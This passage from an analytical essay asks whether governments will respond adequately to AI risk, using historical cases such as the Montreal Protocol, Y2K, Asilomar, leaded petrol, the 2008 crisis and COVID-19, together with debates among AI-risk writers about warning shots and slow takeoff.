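In his work for MIRI, Sinick judged that leaders made many poor decisions before and during the missile crisis. He argued that their handling of the crisis is evidence that elites will handle AI badly, even if the chance of all-out nuclear war was only about 1 percent. Unlike with climate change, they had strong personal reasons to avoid disaster, and they still took the risk. Sinick called this a guess based on a shallow investigation. His argument doesn't depend on Kennedy's much higher estimate, which was one participant's impression of events he could see only in part. Even a 1 percent chance of killing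 hundreds of millions of people is far more than a competent government would accept.

Allison gives leaders more credit. He says that in 1945 or 1950 someone could have got odds of 1,000 to 1 against seven decades without another use of nuclear weapons in war. But even he attributes the long peace between the great powers to "grace and good fortune" as well as wise American statecraft.

### Why survival is weak evidence

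The absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence that governments managed nuclear weapons well. If they managed them so well that the chance of war was only 0.1 percent a year, they would have had about a 92 percent chance of getting through eighty years without one. If they managed them badly and the chance was 1 percent a year, they would still have had about a 45 percent chance. Eighty years without nuclear war therefore favour the first explanation over the second by only about two to one.

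Those eighty years also do not mean that the danger has passed. Glaser (2025) notes in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* that the number of nuclear weapons worldwide is rising for the first time since the Cold War. In its *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026), the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its symbolic clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The setting is a panel's judgement, not a measurement. The panel complained that hard-won understandings between the major powers are collapsing. If so, governments could lose some of the restraint they took decades to develop.

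The record can also mislead because only survivors can study it. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone looking back would find no such war, however reckless leaders had been. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. The problem is only partial for nuclear weapons, because most nuclear wars would have left survivors. It would be complete for a loss of control over AI that killed everyone, because anyone looking back would always find that governments had avoided it so far.

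Zaidi and Dafoe suggest a better way to use the history, which is to give less weight to the outcome than to how leaders took in information, formed beliefs and made plans. They point out that the early nuclear years are a single case, and that one large shock could have changed how it turned out. By that standard, Truman's officials did well to take international control seriously in 1946 but badly to assume that their monopoly would last, since the scientists who built the bomb had told them a year earlier that it would not.

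## What governments did about other foreseen dangers

The early nuclear years are a single case, so it helps to look at what governments did about other dangers that somebody saw coming. In 2013 MIRI asked Jonah Sinick to find past cases that resembled the invention of AGI and to see how policymakers had handled them. Sinick and MIRI settled on six features that would make a case a good guide:

1. The danger arrives at a time that is hard to predict.
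2. The world has very little experience of it.
3. A good outcome may require countries to solve a difficult coordination problem.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Most of these features make a danger harder to deal with, but leaders' personal incentive to act should make a response more likely. A failure by leaders who had that incentive is therefore a worse sign for AI than a failure by leaders who lacked it.

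Sinick found no close match to AI risk. Geomagnetic storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, looked too small to compare. Even the highest estimate he found, $30 billion a year, adds up to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion. Smallpox was still killing about 2 million people a year in 1966, and eradicating it took a worldwide campaign, but people had known the disease for millennia and several countries had already eliminated it. The 2008 crisis came closest, and Sinick called the decisions that led to it a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers will deal successfully with AI risk.

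The six features have held up better than these findings, which MIRI published early to get feedback, warning that it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Sinick based his view of the financial crisis on one book, by the economist Alan Blinder, and on ozone he had summarised the first hundred pages of another.

### Climate change as a guide

Sinick thought climate change was a poor guide to how leaders will respond to AI risk, because most of the harm will fall on poor people in poor countries, which gives the officials who make policy little personal reason to act. He also thought the harm would be small compared with an AI catastrophe. His middle estimate was a loss of about 20 percent of income a year for the poorest people, and he found few scientists who thought even severe warming by 2100 would do more than begin to make some regions uninhabitable.

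The comparison of size is less convincing than it looks, because it compares climate change with AI risk as MIRI saw it, while leaders respond to a risk as they see it. A minister who considers loss of control a remote possibility has no more personal reason to prevent it than to prevent flooding on another continent. Sinick recognised this when he wrote about 2008, suggesting that people who think AI risk is small may decide that someone else should deal with it. Climate change also resembles AI in ways that his six features leave out. The companies that cause the problem earn a great deal from it, and a country that holds back alone may lose business to others.

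His point about personal incentives still holds for leaders who believe AI could kill them, so weak climate policy is poor evidence of what they would do. It better shows how governments treat a danger they accept in principle but don't feel threatened by. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 1990 that greenhouse gases were warming the planet, and annual carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half.

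### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. CFC makers responded with full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

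The United States nevertheless banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. The UN Environment Programme's history *Success in the making* (2012) points out that ozone loss was then still an unproven theory. But these bans were cheap, because pump sprays worked nearly as well. Governments took stronger action only after British scientists reported in May 1985 that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In September 1987, thirteen years after the first warning, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban. By 2017, Andersen and colleagues report, countries had phased out 99 percent of the chemicals that the treaty controls.

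People often attribute this success to the chemical companies already having a cheap substitute. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, in 1980 patented a process for making the leading alternative, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that international rules offered DuPont new and more profitable markets as CFCs were becoming less profitable. If this explanation is complete, the treaty is little help in predicting what governments will do about AI, since nobody has a cheap and safe replacement for AI.

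Edward Parson, a legal scholar who wrote a history of the treaty, rejects this account in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). In 1979 DuPont reported that the alternatives would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. When the threat of regulation receded, DuPont and its competitors stopped looking. They "screamed bloody murder" at the idea of 50 percent cuts. The important technical advances came from early 1988, after governments had signed.

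The economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested the two accounts. She counted the patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 molecules experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, and compared them with counts for industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. The counts for the 14 molecules were low and flat until 1987. By her main estimate, the treaty then raised the number of patents by about 400 percent and the number of articles by about 500 percent. A second method gave smaller increases of about 135 and 180 percent. The number of patents climbed gradually after the treaty. If companies had been hiding a finished substitute, the number would have jumped suddenly as they rushed to patent it before a competitor did.

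Dugoua's evidence makes the story of a ready-made substitute hard to believe, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that governments signed because they expected the cuts to be affordable. Companies could meet much of the first target by recycling CFCs and using them more carefully. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, adds that the United States would have gained from the cuts even if no other country had made them. Dugoua thinks the treaty worked because it began modestly. Each binding cut pushed companies to innovate, which lowered the expected cost of the next cut and made it easier to negotiate.

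### The Y2K computer fault

Early programmers saved memory by recording years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Bob Bemer, who had helped develop the programming language COBOL, warned about this in 1971. The Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Robert (Bob) Bemer papers* calls his warning the first public identification of the problem. He warned again in 1979 and met "nothing but derision", according to Time's *The History And The Hype*. The Pentagon promised to adopt four-digit years around 1974 but took no action.

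By 1995 the New York Stock Exchange had finished a seven-year, $30 million project to correct its systems for the year 2000. A British survey that year found that only 15 percent of senior managers knew about the problem, a former Deloitte consultant recalled in the Gulf Times. In February 1998 President Clinton signed an executive order telling federal agencies to prepare and creating a council to coordinate the work. The order came 27 years after Bemer's first warning and less than two years before the deadline.

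The United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K, and nothing serious went wrong. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the spending necessary in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, yet Italy had no serious trouble. Neither did most of the small businesses that had ignored the problem. Many organisations had also begun their 2000 financial year during 1999 without any critical system failing. Quiggin thinks officials should have seen by mid-1999 that it was safe to leave most systems alone and fix them if they broke.

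The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax, here comes a history lesson* replies that unprepared countries benefited from software patches developed by others. The Senate committee said that these countries probably also did more work in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised. These are fair points about Italy, but they can't explain why experts were so wrong about embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts. Forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail. Tests later in 1999 put the figure at 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower.

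The large financial systems probably needed the Y2K repairs, but much of the other spending was excessive. The research company IDC estimated the excess at $70 billion worldwide, Chris Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald*. The chairman of New Zealand's Y2K commission objected that IDC had based its judgment on countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended much less on computers.

Quiggin blames the overspending on incentives. Anyone who argued for waiting would get little credit for the money saved and a lot of blame if a system failed, while those who wanted to check everything could say, when nothing happened, that the checks had worked. The fixed date added to this pressure, because everybody would find out on 1 January 2000 who had not prepared. Y2K fits Adams's law about slow-moving disasters better than any of his own examples, but AI has no fixed date like the one for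 Y2K.

### Near-Earth asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues reported evidence that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had hit the Earth when the dinosaurs died out. In 1992 a NASA study requested by Congress proposed a worldwide search for dangerous asteroids. Two years later astronomers watched pieces of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark marks, some wider than the Earth.

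In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, and it reached that goal by about 2011. A 2005 law required it to find 90 percent of those at least 140 metres across by 2020, but by then it had found fewer than half. NASA made better progress in learning to move asteroids. In September 2022 one of its spacecraft deliberately hit a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

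In a 2013 post, Muehlhauser used asteroids to show that elites act on visible signals, but acting in this case required very little of them. In 2009, NASA was still spending only about $4 million a year searching for asteroids. No company profited from leaving them alone, and no country could gain an advantage over its rivals by ignoring them. Even so, Congress set a target without providing enough money to meet it.

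### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the new DNA into living *E. coli*, but decided not to after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. At a meeting a year later, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms, and scientists there voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) reconstructs what followed.

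In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired asked scientists to suspend certain experiments, and everyone complied. The suspension lasted until an international conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where participants wrote safety guidelines that were stricter for riskier experiments. In 1976, four years after Pollack's warning, the US National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of the country's biological research, made similar guidelines a condition of funding. Companies followed them voluntarily.

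It is unclear whether these precautions protected anybody, because the research turned out to be fairly safe. Grace therefore asks how much they would have helped if the danger had been real. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and the precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. They would halve the harm from an organism that causes stomach aches, but if the organism could destroy civilisation, they would only delay that by about a month. The same reasoning applies to AI safety measures that make each dangerous system less likely to escape control but let developers keep building more.

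The conference did improve laboratory safety in general. Scientists had been moving into the field from other subjects without learning how to handle microbes, and the guidelines forced them to learn.

Grace found similarities to AI. The risks were new and speculative, and a mistake might have been too harmful to learn from. But the biologists were considering experiments they already wanted to do, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they had spent little time on dangers more than five years away. Some of the field's most respected scientists led the effort, which Grace considered a difference from AI in 2015. That difference is much smaller now that leading AI scientists warn about extinction.

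The biologists also wanted to stop the government from regulating them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* describes only six cases that seem somewhat similar to AI development. It lists the threat of government action and a small field among the conditions that help self-governance. AI research is no longer a small field, and its leading laboratories compete for customers as well as scientific credit.

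### Leaded petrol

In 1921 the chemist Thomas Midgley discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking, and gasoline containing it went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after making the compound at a refinery in New Jersey, and several cities and states banned the fuel. At a government conference in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhaust fumes would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed.

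A committee of experts spent a few months studying the effects of leaded petrol on about 250 people, mostly drivers and garage workers. It found no good reason to ban the fuel but recommended further research. The government then left most of that research to the industry for about forty years, which is harder to defend than the committee's decision.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead in their bodies as people naturally would. The US government ordered the first cuts in the lead added to petrol in 1973, forty-eight years after Henderson's warning. It also required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. This helped to remove lead, although the rule's purpose was to protect catalytic converters, which lead ruined and which new cars needed to meet other pollution limits. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead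 in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Safer ways to prevent knocking had existed from the start. Midgley's own team had shown that alcohol worked, but nobody could patent alcohol.

### The 2008 financial crisis

In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who ran the US agency that regulates futures trading, published a paper asking whether privately traded derivatives needed new rules. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as whether borrowers repay their mortgages. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Arthur Levitt publicly opposed her the same day. That September a hedge fund with enormous derivatives positions nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve organised a rescue by the big banks. Congress then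 temporarily blocked Born from issuing rules, and in 2000 it exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

Eight years later the insurer AIG needed a government rescue, largely because it had sold derivatives that insured mortgage investments. Congress imposed broad rules on derivatives in 2010, twelve years after Born's paper and two years after the crash.

People still disagree about whether Born's rules would have prevented the crisis. She had warned about derivatives, not house prices, and her agency had no power over the banks that made bad mortgage loans. Most members of the official inquiry blamed the 2000 exemption, among many other causes, while dissenting members put more weight on cheap credit or government housing policy. With better rules, regulators might at least have seen how exposed AIG was.

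MIRI quotes Sinick's diagnosis that important officials were overconfident and neglected unlikely disasters. He also noticed that some risks belonged to no agency, so nobody felt responsible for them. But the Senate's Y2K report singles out Greenspan and Levitt for praise, for work they were doing at about the time they opposed Born. Levitt's SEC took action against brokers who failed to report on their readiness. Overconfidence is therefore an incomplete explanation, since the same men took one unlikely disaster seriously and dismissed another. Unlike the danger from derivatives, Y2K had a date and a fault that engineers could look for. Banks also stood to lose money if they ignored Y2K, whereas they were making a great deal of money from derivatives.

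### What separates success from failure

| Danger | First credible warning | Evidence at the time | Who lost from acting | Binding action | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | 1974 | Chemical theory, then visible loss over Antarctica from 1985 | CFC makers and users | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 | Countries phased out 99% of the chemicals by 2017 |
| Y2K | 1971 | A fault that engineers could test for | Taxpayers and owners of computers | US executive order, 1998 | 27 | No serious failures, but a lot of waste |
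| Near-Earth asteroids | 1980 | Traces of an ancient impact, then a comet hitting Jupiter | Almost nobody | US law requiring a search, 2005 | 25 | NASA found most large asteroids but missed its target for smaller ones |
| Recombinant DNA | 1972 | Expert judgement | Biologists with experiments waiting | US funding rules, 1976 | 4 | No known disaster, and probably little danger |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | Deaths of workers, but no proof of harm to the public | Car, oil and chemical companies | US limits, 1973 | 48 | Decades of poisoning |
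| 2008 financial crisis | 1998 | A hedge fund's near-collapse | Banks that dealt in derivatives | US financial reform law, 2010 | 12 | The rules came two years after the crash |

The successes did not always have shorter delays than the failures. The US government took 27 years to act on Y2K and still finished in time, because Bemer had given it 29 years' notice. It took 12 years to act on derivatives, which was too late. The fastest response was to recombinant DNA, where the people who saw the danger were the ones who had to stop work. For AI, the important number is how long governments have to act, which nobody knows.

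Visible evidence helped, but governments sometimes acted without it and sometimes ignored it. The United States banned CFC sprays before anyone had measured ozone loss, because the ban cost so little. The deaths at the New Jersey refinery shocked people, but they made leaded petrol look like a danger only to factory workers, and the damage to everybody else was invisible without careful measurement. AI misuse resembles the refinery deaths, since anyone can understand a cyberattack. Loss of control is closer to lead in the air, and a government that reacted only to visible incidents could address misuse but miss this less visible danger.

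The ozone case suggests that governments don't need to wait for a substitute, because a binding limit can push companies to invent one. That is encouraging for AI, because a rule that developers must prove they can control a system before releasing it would give them a strong reason to learn how. But chemists in 1987 had 14 promising molecules to work on, and nobody has a comparable list of methods for controlling a superintelligence. The history of petrol also shows that companies may not adopt a substitute even when one exists. Alcohol was available as an additive, but they preferred a product they could patent.

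Profit seems to matter most. In the two failures, leaded petrol and derivatives, the rules critics wanted threatened a very profitable product. By contrast, DuPont could stop making CFCs and sell something else to the same customers, and banks that prepared for Y2K kept their whole business. Requiring better safeguards for AI would leave companies with a product to sell, as the Montreal Protocol did. But a limit on how capable AI may become would take away the product investors are paying for, and governments should expect the kind of resistance Born met.

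These cases give little support to an argument optimists rely on heavily, that leaders will act because an AI catastrophe would kill them too. Officials, executives and their children breathed the same leaded air as everyone else, and the financial crisis hurt many powerful people, as Sinick pointed out. People act on a personal danger only once they believe in it, and in both cases the profits gave influential people a reason not to believe.

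### The limits of hand-picked cases

These six cases cannot establish a success rate. Even if they were a random sample and the first four in the table counted as successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 96 percent. They are well-known episodes, not a random sample, and replacing just asteroids and Y2K with asbestos and tobacco would make governments look much worse.

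Forgetting disasters that never happened leads to the opposite error. In the early 1970s scientists warned that a large fleet of supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer. Andersen and colleagues credit such warnings with helping to end American plans to build one. That is debatable, because Congress had already cut off funding in 1971, when critics were also complaining about noise and cost. But few people now think of ozone damage from these airliners as a danger that anyone averted, and a list of famous disasters would not include it.

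The dates depend on judgement as well. Bemer's warning about Y2K counts as the first credible one because he turned out to be right about the fault, while historians have less reason to record equally confident warnings that proved wrong. The delay for ozone shrinks from thirteen years to four if the American ban on sprays counts as the first binding action. Two of the successes, recombinant DNA and Y2K, involved dangers that experts had overestimated. They are still evidence that people will act on a warning, but they can't show that the action would have been enough if the danger had been as large as people feared.

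### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace's later *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) partly corrects for the forgotten cases by looking for cases of restraint instead of disaster. It lists technologies that appear to have real economic value but that people have slowed or avoided over safety or ethics, including human cloning, genetic modification of people, geoengineering and some kinds of medical research. For example, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year. Many countries have avoided human cloning without any treaty between them. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that economic pressure is weaker than many suppose.

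She offered the list as a set of guesses, and the research group AI Impacts has since looked more closely at a few of them. Its catalogue, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, lists only three cases as investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It classes CFCs, like many other cases, as only plausible.

The three cases investigated involved very large sums. Geoengineering would cool the planet by means such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, but opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has prevented most of the research. The incentive that Quiggin saw in Y2K partly explains restraint in general. Regulators are blamed when they approve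 something that goes wrong, but get almost no blame when they block something that would have gone well. An official who could refuse permission for a new AI model would probably feel the same pressure.

This list is as hand-picked as the other one, since Grace was looking for examples of restraint. The examples are evidence that societies can hold a technology back, but some were mistakes that led to deaths, so they are much weaker evidence that societies choose the right technologies to hold back.

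AI Impacts gives several reasons why the pattern may not extend to AI. It is often unclear who would have profited from geoengineering or faster vaccine trials, whereas AI companies plainly expect to profit from AI. Inspectors can also recognise a half-built nuclear power station more easily than a data centre training a dangerous model. And most of the technologies on the list do harm roughly in proportion to how much people use them, so partial restraint still reduces the harm, but it may not be enough for AI if a single system can cause a global catastrophe.

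## Whether a disaster or near miss changes policy: the case of COVID-19

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer, and Congress regulated derivatives two years after the 2008 crash. Many people who doubt that leaders will act on forecasts about AI therefore hope a frightening incident will persuade them to. Yudkowsky thinks no incident will be clear enough to do that. Nate Soares thinks COVID-19 was clear enough, and that governments still failed to learn an easy lesson from it.

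### Smoke without an alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that people misunderstand what a fire alarm does. When one sounds, everyone knows at the same moment that they can leave without looking foolish. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire, because most alarms are false. Yudkowsky expects AI to produce many warning signs but nothing that works like a fire alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign until somebody has built AGI.

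He relies on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire in a small room, either alone or in groups of three, while the experimenters let in smoke through a vent. According to a textbook chapter from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, students on their own noticed the smoke in about 5 seconds, and 75 percent reported it within four minutes. Groups took more than 20 seconds on average to notice it, and someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, even after it had filled the room. If each group member had been as likely to report the smoke as a student sitting alone, someone would have done so in about 98 percent of the groups. In another version, two actors pretended not to care about the smoke, and only 10 percent of the real participants responded.

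The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person looks to the others to see whether there is an emergency, finds them calm, and stays calm too. Yudkowsky thinks people who say they are uncertain about AI are often in this position and fear embarrassment more than being wrong.

He also argues that experts are bad at recognising the signs that a breakthrough is near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Officials know less than the people doing the work, so they are even less likely to recognise the signs.

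Grace (2021) doubts that fire alarms work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks groups usually escape danger more gradually. Evidence builds up, people argue about it, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for the rest. Social pressure slows this process but doesn't stop it, though Grace admits that the process is not obviously good enough for AI. The textbook offers her some support, citing a 2011 analysis of more than 100 studies which found that the presence of other people makes less difference when somebody clearly needs help.

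Events since 2017 fit Grace's account of embarrassment better than Yudkowsky's. A minister who worries about AI can now cite a UN panel and a letter from leading scientists, and no single event made that possible. Yudkowsky was more accurate about disagreement, since experts still disagree about whether loss of control is a serious danger. In any case, an experiment on students who had a few minutes to react is weak evidence about governments, which can commission studies and argue for years.

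Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure" gives another reason to doubt that a scare will help. He imagines a country where the password to each person's bank accounts is a nine-digit number, and thieves reveal a hundred million of these numbers. He expects the country to carry on much as before, because a country competent enough to respond well would never have set up such a system. As a law this is too strong, since the governments that ignored Molina and Rowland's full warning about CFCs later dealt with the problem very well. But the pandemic could still test its prediction.

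### Krakovna's comparison with a slow takeoff

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, compared the pandemic to a slow AI takeoff early in the outbreak, in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She used Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. People find this scenario reassuring because it gives institutions time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic gave institutions the same opportunities and that most wasted them.

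Governments had learned some useful lessons from SARS, a related disease that spread much less widely. But COVID-19 behaved differently, and people without symptoms could pass it on. Krakovna likewise expects advanced AI to behave differently from weaker AI, so methods that worked on weaker AI may not work on advanced AI.

Experts had warned for years that a coronavirus outbreak was likely. Western countries then had at least a month to prepare while COVID-19 spread in China, but most did not stock up on protective equipment or get ready to test people. These measures were cheap and the danger was familiar. Krakovna thought this was a bad sign for the response to AI risk, which is less tangible and less well understood.

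*Consensus on the problem.* As late as March 2020, many people were dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". A government that wanted to act in time had to act before people agreed there was a problem, and risk appearing to panic.

One reader objected that the pandemic was much more like a fast takeoff, because the virus went from unknown to everywhere within a few months. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus but would be quick for a danger that took years to develop. Shah also hoped that developers would learn from the failures of weak AI systems long before an emergency, in which case it would matter less how fast governments can mobilise.

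Krakovna agreed that the response in 2020 is a better guide to a takeoff that lasts months, but said that the right comparison for a slow takeoff is how ready governments were before 2020. That seems a fair answer, and it reflects badly on governments, because they had years to stockpile masks. Shah also pointed out that a slow takeoff might never produce the sense of crisis that made governments hurry in March 2020.

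In a later comment, Krakovna added evidence on each side. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas". Canada and Britain banned travel from some countries to keep out the Omicron variant when it was already spreading at home. But governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than they had to the original virus. This gave Krakovna some hope that smaller AI disasters could teach institutions to react better, at least to dangers like those they had already faced.

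Death rates also varied widely between countries. By one reader's count in 2020, the median European country had suffered more than ten times as many deaths per million people as the best performers, such as Taiwan. A government that handled COVID-19 well protected its own citizens whatever its neighbours did, but good government at home would protect them much less from an AI system that escaped control abroad. The worst-performing governments therefore matter more for AI than they did in the pandemic.

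### Soares's test

Soares set out the most pessimistic reading in October 2022. In early 2021 he had been advising people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risks, as a practice run for AI. His test was whether the world would ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses or other pathogens more dangerous, for example by helping them spread. If the world could not agree on a ban after a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, he argued, it would not coordinate on AI.

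Soares chose the test because it looked easy. Governments often pay for the laboratories, so they can stop the work by withholding the money. He described the economic interest in continuing it as "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it’s cool and might be helpful". By contrast, AI has vast commercial interests behind it, and the catastrophe it could cause is more abstract than a pandemic that has just happened. Yet by late 2022, he wrote, the campaigners against the laboratory work had achieved "approximately nothing". No global ban was in sight, and governments were neglecting more useful work, such as investment in vaccine infrastructure. A reader added that $30 billion for pandemic preparedness had dropped out of President Biden's main spending plan, though Congress approved some smaller sums.

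Soares was challenging the belief that governments are needed, are failing now, and will act sensibly after a warning shot. Anyone who holds it, he said, has to explain why sensible voices would be so much more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021. He did not say that everyone must despair, since people who think AI will go well without government help can ignore the COVID-19 example.

### Replies to Soares

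Several readers replied that governments have reacted strongly to other threats. One listed Y2K, the tracking of asteroids, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons with US support. The 2001 attacks are the best example of a shock that changed policy quickly. Anthrax attacks followed immediately, and during President George W. Bush's first term the government tightened its oversight of dangerous pathogens and sped up the development of treatments, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*. But a shock can also make a government act on the wrong problem. The Iraq War, which followed the 2001 attacks, was on Muehlhauser's list of elite failures.

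Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, said the only viable counterargument he had heard was that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even when the first is objectively harder. Because government is "big and diverse and crazy", he argued, its failure on pandemics leaves some hope, perhaps 10 percent, that it would behave sensibly about AI.

Advisers may also gain influence as they get older. Soares raised this possibility himself and had some sympathy for it. The people he had in mind had worked on pandemic policy for only a few years, and would be far more senior if another pandemic struck in twenty. One reader said that campaigners in other fields expect a major reform to take six to ten years, with many failures. A British reader had found it easy to influence policy during the pandemic and was disappointed only that so few people were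 trying. These are good reasons not to judge a campaign after two years, but they are less comforting for AI, because advisers who need twenty years to become senior will be too late if dangerous systems arrive in five.

A defender of Soares answered that past successes are beside the point because AI is a much harder problem than Y2K or anything else governments have solved. To rely on governments to handle AI, the defender argued, people would need some sign that good advice can make at least one government perform better than any government ever has. No such sign appeared during COVID-19, which was probably the best opportunity anyone would get to look for one.

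The test also has a problem, because banning gain-of-function research is an obvious response to COVID-19 only if the research might have caused it. According to The New Atlantis, most scientists still think the virus probably came from animals, while several American agencies, including the CIA, favour a laboratory leak with low or moderate confidence. A government that did nothing about the research may have been unable to act, or it may have believed the scientists. An AI incident could be just as ambiguous if experts disagreed about whether to blame the system or the people who set it up.

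### How much one failure should count

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much someone should learn from a failure like this. Suppose governments are either generally capable or not, with equal probability. Capable governments have a 60 percent chance of passing the pandemic test and a 50 percent chance of passing the AI test. The others have a 10 percent chance and a 5 percent chance. Before either test, the chance that governments will pass the AI test is 27.5 percent, the average of 50 and 5 percent.

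Governments then fail the pandemic test. Capable governments fail it 40 percent of the time and the others 90 percent of the time, so the failure lowers the probability that governments are capable from 50 percent to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31 percent. The chance of passing the AI test is now 0.31 × 50 percent plus 0.69 × 5 percent, or about 19 percent. This is a substantial fall, but the chance is still more than two thirds of what it was originally.

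Kokotajlo's point makes the fall smaller. Suppose there is only a 50 percent chance that competence carries over from pandemics to AI, and that if it doesn't, the pandemic is no evidence of how governments will handle AI. The chance of passing the AI test then falls only from 27.5 percent to about 23 percent. If competence never carries over, the chance doesn't fall at all.

Repeated failures are stronger evidence than a single one. If competence is general, a second failure on an unrelated, equally difficult test would bring the chance down to about 12 percent. But the shortage of masks, the late lockdowns and the slow testing all happened in one emergency, often under the same officials, so they should not count as separate tests of competence.

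The calculation also helps explain Soares's pessimism. His defender thinks AI is so hard that even capable governments would rarely pass. If capable governments had a 10 percent chance and other governments had a 1 percent chance, the overall chance would start at 5.5 percent and fall to just under 4 percent after the pandemic. Someone who starts with those numbers is pessimistic almost entirely because they think AI is so hard, and COVID-19 hardly changes their view.

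### The American ban

After Soares published his argument, a reader asked whether he would think differently if governments restricted gain-of-function research within the next year. Governments didn't restrict it in that time, but the United States has since.

Specialists were arguing about this research long before the pandemic. In 2012 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu, which kills about half the people known to catch it, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An expert board first advised the researchers to leave out the details, then reversed its advice. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding some experiments of this kind. These near misses changed policy faster than COVID-19 did, but the government lifted the pause after three years.

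In May 2024 the government published a policy to tighten its oversight, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order that called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then announced that it would end its support for such work in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest.

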